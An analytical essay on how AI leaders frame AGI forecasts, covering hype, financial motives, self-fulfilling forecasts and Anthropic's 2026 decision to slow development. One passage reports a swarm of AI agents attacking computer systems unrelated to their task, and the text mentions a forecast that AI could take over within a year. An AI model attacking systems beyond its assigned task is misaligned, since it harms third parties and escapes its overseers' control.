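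In the race frame, the danger is that a rival builds AGI first. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the US senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. The article argues that officials and AI companies use such talk to persuade the public to give up regulation. Companies also race each other. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

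Promises of abundance make delaying AI seem harmful. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and in December 2026 he predicted the end of the common cold, Sanders reports. If AI will cure diseases, more people die with every month of delay. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew that conclusion in 2023, when he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" (quoted in Belsunces Gonçalves).

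Other public messages warn of catastrophe. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

One text can use all four frames. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He then argues for slowing down because the risks are serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei always opens with AI's great potential, and complains that he asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does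 their job.

### Barkett's comparison of two essays

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), the closest study of this rhetoric, compares *The Intelligence Age*, which Barkett puts at about 1,000 words, with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which came out a few weeks later and is about ten times as long. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading for examining how a text's wording, inclusions and omissions relate to its writer's position. He read each essay separately, then looked for what they shared despite their different styles, and found four rhetorical moves in both.

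In "self-exemption", a writer rejects the role of prophet and then adopts it. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk about the world after AGI "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then predicts the end of most cancers, a doubled human lifespan and the permanent triumph of liberal democracy.

"Teleological naturalization" means presenting AGI as the next step in history, even though particular companies and investors chose to build it. Sam Altman, for example, traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to an Intelligence Age, and says the path there is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He reduces decades of rival research programmes and huge investments to "deep learning worked".

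A writer who uses "qualified acknowledgment" admits a problem but gives it no weight. Altman, for example, mentions job losses, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

The last move, "implicit indispensability", makes a company seem essential without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors. Amodei names Anthropic only twice, but his readers know it is building the kind of AI he credits with these cures.

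Barkett argues that two rivals with different cultures would normally try to sound different, so the shared pattern probably comes partly from the position their companies are in. Two essays are thin support for this, especially since both belong to the same genre. An academic with no stake in AI might also invoke history and concede a few risks in a hopeful essay about the future. Analyzing such essays in the same way would help separate the effect of the genre from that of the company. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may explain some of the likeness. He has no evidence about readers, so the study cannot show that the moves persuade anyone.

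The third move is the most debatable in Amodei's case. His essay lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and the need for data. Barkett thinks the list mainly makes optimistic numbers look calculated. But Amodei's main guess is that AI would speed up biology about tenfold, which is modest given that he imagines millions of tireless geniuses doing the work, so the limits do seem to have lowered his estimate. Barkett argues only that the two men's visions cannot replace a wider public debate, not that either man is wrong about AGI.

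### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves distinguishes ordinary hype, about a product that soon arrives and disappoints people, from "deep hype", the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some undefined time. Such a promise is "nearly impossible to verify in the present", so it can keep attracting attention and investment for years.

The paper draws on statements and documents by prominent figures in the field and identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain this. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Vagueness helps raise money because each investor can imagine a different product. Warnings of doom also contribute, since they make AGI seem powerful and close and let the people building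 it pose as humanity's guardians.

The theory fits Altman's remarks about the 2030s well, but it fits less well when forecasters commit themselves, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded its own scenario. Belsunces Gonçalves also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he lists dates and funding rounds without testing whether they move together. One of his own examples is evidence against a link. In 2011, long before the present investment boom, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which is close to the date Hassabis gives now. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible, an assumption that was disputed in 2025 and is much harder to defend after the results of 2026.

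### Whether the framing changes beliefs

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the criticism as it applies to individuals, but it does not show how such talk affects governments, which have limited time and money. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) pointed out that Altman's proposal to Congress for licensing AI was "not for what these models are capable of today", and that Altman avoided questions about privacy and copyright.

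Specialists seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), people who worked in machine learning or had studied it to master's level rated their agreement with various claims before and after reading one of four short texts about AI risk. None of the texts changed their beliefs significantly. The participants may have already known the arguments and made up their minds, or the texts may have been too short to change them.

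Different audiences respond differently to the same wording. In the summer of 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with that year's extinction statement, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did the next year. The general public's expectations can also differ from what the industry tells it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that Swedes thought transformative developments unlikely, unlike people who predict either catastrophe or rapid progress. This could lead governments to spend too little on long-term safety, according to the study.

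None of these studies tested the effect of headlining a near date. A researcher could show one group "AGI as soon as 2027" and another "a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2040", then ask both when they expect AGI. Both statements could describe the same forecast, so any difference in the answers would measure the effect of the headline wording.

### Forecasters with a financial stake

The most common objection to the forecasts is that the companies' leaders profit from them. In April 2025, OpenAI arranged to raise up to $40 billion, then the largest private funding round for a technology startup. It said the money would pay for AGI research. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Investors will pay far more for a company that may soon do most of the world's office work than for one that sells a good writing assistant. Leaders therefore have a reason to name early dates,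 and employees who own shares have a reason to agree with them. O'Shaughnessy adds that the media also reward hype and that politicians are poorly equipped to judge the claims.

One argument against reading the forecasts as marketing is that the same leaders also warn of terrible harm. Amodei published a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. In December, Altman said his confidence that fully automated self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high".

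Warnings can serve a company, however, because they imply that its product is powerful and because strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large firms. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, notes that his support for regulation has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry about where AI was heading. A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker also gives something up, such as by accepting months of delay.

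People outside the companies also forecast early dates. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and Christiano thinks AI could take over within a year, as Mowshowitz reports. This weakens the objection but does not remove it. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and several of the outsiders' calculations start from Anthropic's figures, so any exaggeration in those figures could carry over into their results.

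Other outsiders read the same evidence differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report on Anthropic covers the automation of AI research but does not address whether this would produce an AI that matches experts in other fields. Someone who expects the need for data from the outside world to delay progress in those fields therefore has no reason to change their mind.

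A company leader's prediction that AGI is near is weaker evidence if the leader has a motive to make it, though the motive doesn't make the prediction false. Suppose a reader gives AGI within three years a 20% chance, and thinks a company leader would predict it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Hearing the leader's prediction should raise her estimate only to 22%. If she thinks an independent expert would predict it 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, the expert's prediction should raise her estimate to 47%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a reader can give a leader's prediction less weight without concluding that AGI is far away.

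The discount for financial interest applies to testimony. If Anthropic publishes a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce, Amodei's shareholding does not affect the result. Financial interest also may not be what causes the leaders' forecasts, since people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to found AI companies. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped found Anthropic. The leaders' recent record is better than the objection implies, because they were only slightly too optimistic while most other groups expected too little progress.

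### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. According to Barkett, researchers who study expectations in technology argue that promises attract money, skilled staff and legitimacy, which make the promised result more likely. In the classic case, chip manufacturers treated Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, as a schedule to meet. Altman describes a similar "flywheel" in AI, in which the economic value that AI creates pays for more data centres, which run stronger AI. But if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, more data centres may not bring it much closer.

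A forecast can also keep itself from coming true by frightening people into slowing down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that expert warnings raise the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI, which makes cooperation between countries more attractive. But concern does not automatically become policy. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. About 60% of the public supported the pause in a survey, but the leading companies carried on. Twenty-eight countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recorded their concern about catastrophic risks but did not require anyone to slow down.

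Herbert Simon, whose forecast about computer chess came true thirty years late, showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be accurate even when people react to it. The forecaster has to publish the number that will be right after the reaction. Let f be the published probability of AGI by some date and g(f) the true probability once people have read it. An accurate forecast satisfies

f = g(f)

Suppose that with no forecast the chance is 40%, and that each percentage point published draws in enough investment to add 0.3 points:

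g(f) = 0.4 + 0.3f

A forecaster who publishes 40% makes the true chance 52%. The accurate forecast is 0.4/0.7, or 57%. Now suppose that the chance would be 60% with no forecast, and that each point published prompts enough caution to remove half a point:

g(f) = 0.6 − 0.5f

If an event has a 60% chance of happening when no forecast is published, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point, then publishing 60% would cut the chance to 30%. The accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing it would lower the chance to 40%. In practice, some people respond to a forecast by slowing down while others speed up, and nobody knows how large either effect is. Few AI forecasters attempt the calculation, and the AI Futures Project leaves out the first effect by assuming that nobody deliberately slows down.

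### Anthropic's decision to slow down

In September 2026, a forecast prompted some restraint. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting slower progress. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

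He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

The second essay, published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. It also announced that Anthropic, without waiting for a law, was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are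 rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to safety projects.

As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

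*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model for separate estimates. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies use to develop more capable models.

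| Measure | Estimate by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks later | Lifland | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |
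| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

The pretraining delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period has a larger effect, but this is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are rough. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. His figures for the waiting periods also assume that the periods apply throughout takeoff, which is far more than one company's experiment guarantees.

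Lifland welcomed the announcement as a step in the right direction, but wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement. Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought that 14 days amounted to slowing to 85 km/h.

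The announcement also bears on the argument about motives, because delaying a model and moving 100 staff put a company at a disadvantage in a race. These steps are therefore better evidence that Amodei believes his warnings than another essay would be. However, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss.

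Restraint has so far delayed AI development by only two or three days, which is too little to explain the failure if no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027. A cap that delayed the industry by a year would make the forecasts harder to judge, because a missed date could mean either that the forecasters were wrong or that people had listened to them.
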